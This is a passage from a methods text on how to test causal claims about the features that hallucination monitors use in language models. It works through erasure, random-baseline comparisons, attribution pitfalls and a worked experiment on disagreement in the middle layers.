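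Removing one direction can be enough to erase a yes-or-no property from a model's hidden states if that direction is the difference between the two classes' average hidden states. Lee and colleagues removed this difference for hallucinated and factual answers, but they did not show that this changed how often the target model hallucinated. Their experiment tested the detector, and they could have tested the model too by running it on the erased states.

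After erasure, the hidden states may still contain information that is useful to the model but that a linear probe can't read. Erasure is also limited because many monitor features, including attention entropy, are not directions in the hidden state. Erasing information about a head's attention entropy from the hidden states does not set the head's attention to any particular pattern.

### Comparing interventions with random ones

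A researcher can also intervene on the components the monitor ranked highest, as Katzy and colleagues did with attention heads. *H-Neurons* (2025) selects neurons by their weights in a sparse hallucination classifier and calls those weights "directly interpretable". Correlations between neurons and suppressor effects make that doubtful, but researchers can still use the weights to choose which neurons to test in an experiment.

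Such an experiment needs a comparison with random components. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) changed neurons associated with medical hallucinations and measured how far the model's output moved. Changing random neurons moved it by 0.008 on the paper's scale. Changing the selected neurons moved it 0.0042 further, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096 for the difference, and none of 16 comparisons across models and datasets was significant after correction for multiple testing. The selected neurons helped to detect hallucinations but gave no reliable way to change them. Without the random set, the researchers could have mistaken the movement for a causal effect of hallucination neurons.

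Attribution can also point to the wrong components. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether a model reports that researchers have inserted a concept into its hidden states. Removing the 200 transcoder units that most directly promoted the answer "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection, while removing fewer than 200 units that directly opposed "Yes" cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The attribution method measures direct effects on the output and isn't SHAP, but the sign of an attribution was a poor guide, as it was for Katzy and colleagues.

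Good designs include checks beyond a comparison with a random set. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) both suppresses and amplifies its selected neurons, since changing a cause in either direction should change the outcome, and checks that the output remains well formed. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) states in advance what would count against its hypothesis. For the hypothesis to hold, removing the selected units must affect ungrammatical sentences, leave grammatical ones alone, and affect the first group more than the second. The equivalent for a hallucination monitor is to test responses that were originally right as well as those that were wrong.

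Changing the same number of units doesn't guarantee changes of the same size. A unit with an activation of 20 will usually matter more than one with an activation of 0.1, regardless of what they represent. Jiang therefore also compared each probe direction with random directions along which the hidden states varied by a similar amount. For unit 91814 in CRV, the fair comparison would be with other strongly active units in the last layer.

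A component can pass all these checks and still be dispensable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied units in GPT-2 that respond to particular names, in sentences where the model has to choose between two people. Removing one unit weakened the model's preference for that unit's name and had almost no effect on other names. With fifteen units removed at once, 98% of the model's answers were still correct.

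### Testing a claim about middle-layer disagreement

*Latent Debate* found that the variance of True-or-False readings in the middle layers ranked first in its monitor. Suppose a researcher concludes from this that disagreement in the middle layers causes hallucination. The four tests would apply to that claim as follows.

The researcher could first replace the variance with a purer measure of disagreement, the share of readings on the minority side, then remove that column and retrain the monitor. If AUROC doesn't fall, the monitor can do without the column. The causal claim could still be true, because other columns might carry the same information.

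For the control task, the researcher would shuffle the hallucination labels among claims with the same topic and the same answer from the model. If a monitor trained on the shuffled labels did as well as the original, the original's score would not be evidence that disagreement accompanies errors.

Erasure would remove the difference between True and False from the middle-layer hidden states. This would remove both agreement and disagreement, so a change in the answers would not show which one mattered. If erasure changed the answers no more than removing random directions did, that would be strong evidence against the claim, provided new probes confirmed that the difference was gone.

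The decisive experiment changes the disagreement itself. A logit-lens reading of True against False depends on the hidden state's position along one direction, after normalisation. The researcher can push hidden states along that direction to bring the readings together:

| Condition | Readings at four tokens | Mean | Average size | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
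| Same mean, no disagreement | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Same size, no disagreement | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

No single change can remove the disagreement while preserving both the mean and the size, so the experiment needs one version that preserves the mean and another that preserves the size. An effect that appeared in only one version might come from the quantity that version didn't preserve. The researcher would also spread the readings apart in claims where they originally agreed, and move other hidden states the same distance in random directions.

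If the claim is true, reducing disagreement between the readings should make hallucinations rarer, adding disagreement should make them more common, and both effects should be larger than those of the random pushes. Suppose the model hallucinates on 30% of new claims both before and after disagreement is reduced. New readings confirm that disagreement stayed low throughout the middle layers, and the 95% interval for the difference from random pushes runs from −1 to +1 percentage points. If adding disagreement has just as little effect, the researcher should reject the claim that disagreement, as the logit lens measures it, causes a substantial share of this model's hallucinations on such claims. An interval from −10 to +10 points would be too wide to support or reject that claim.
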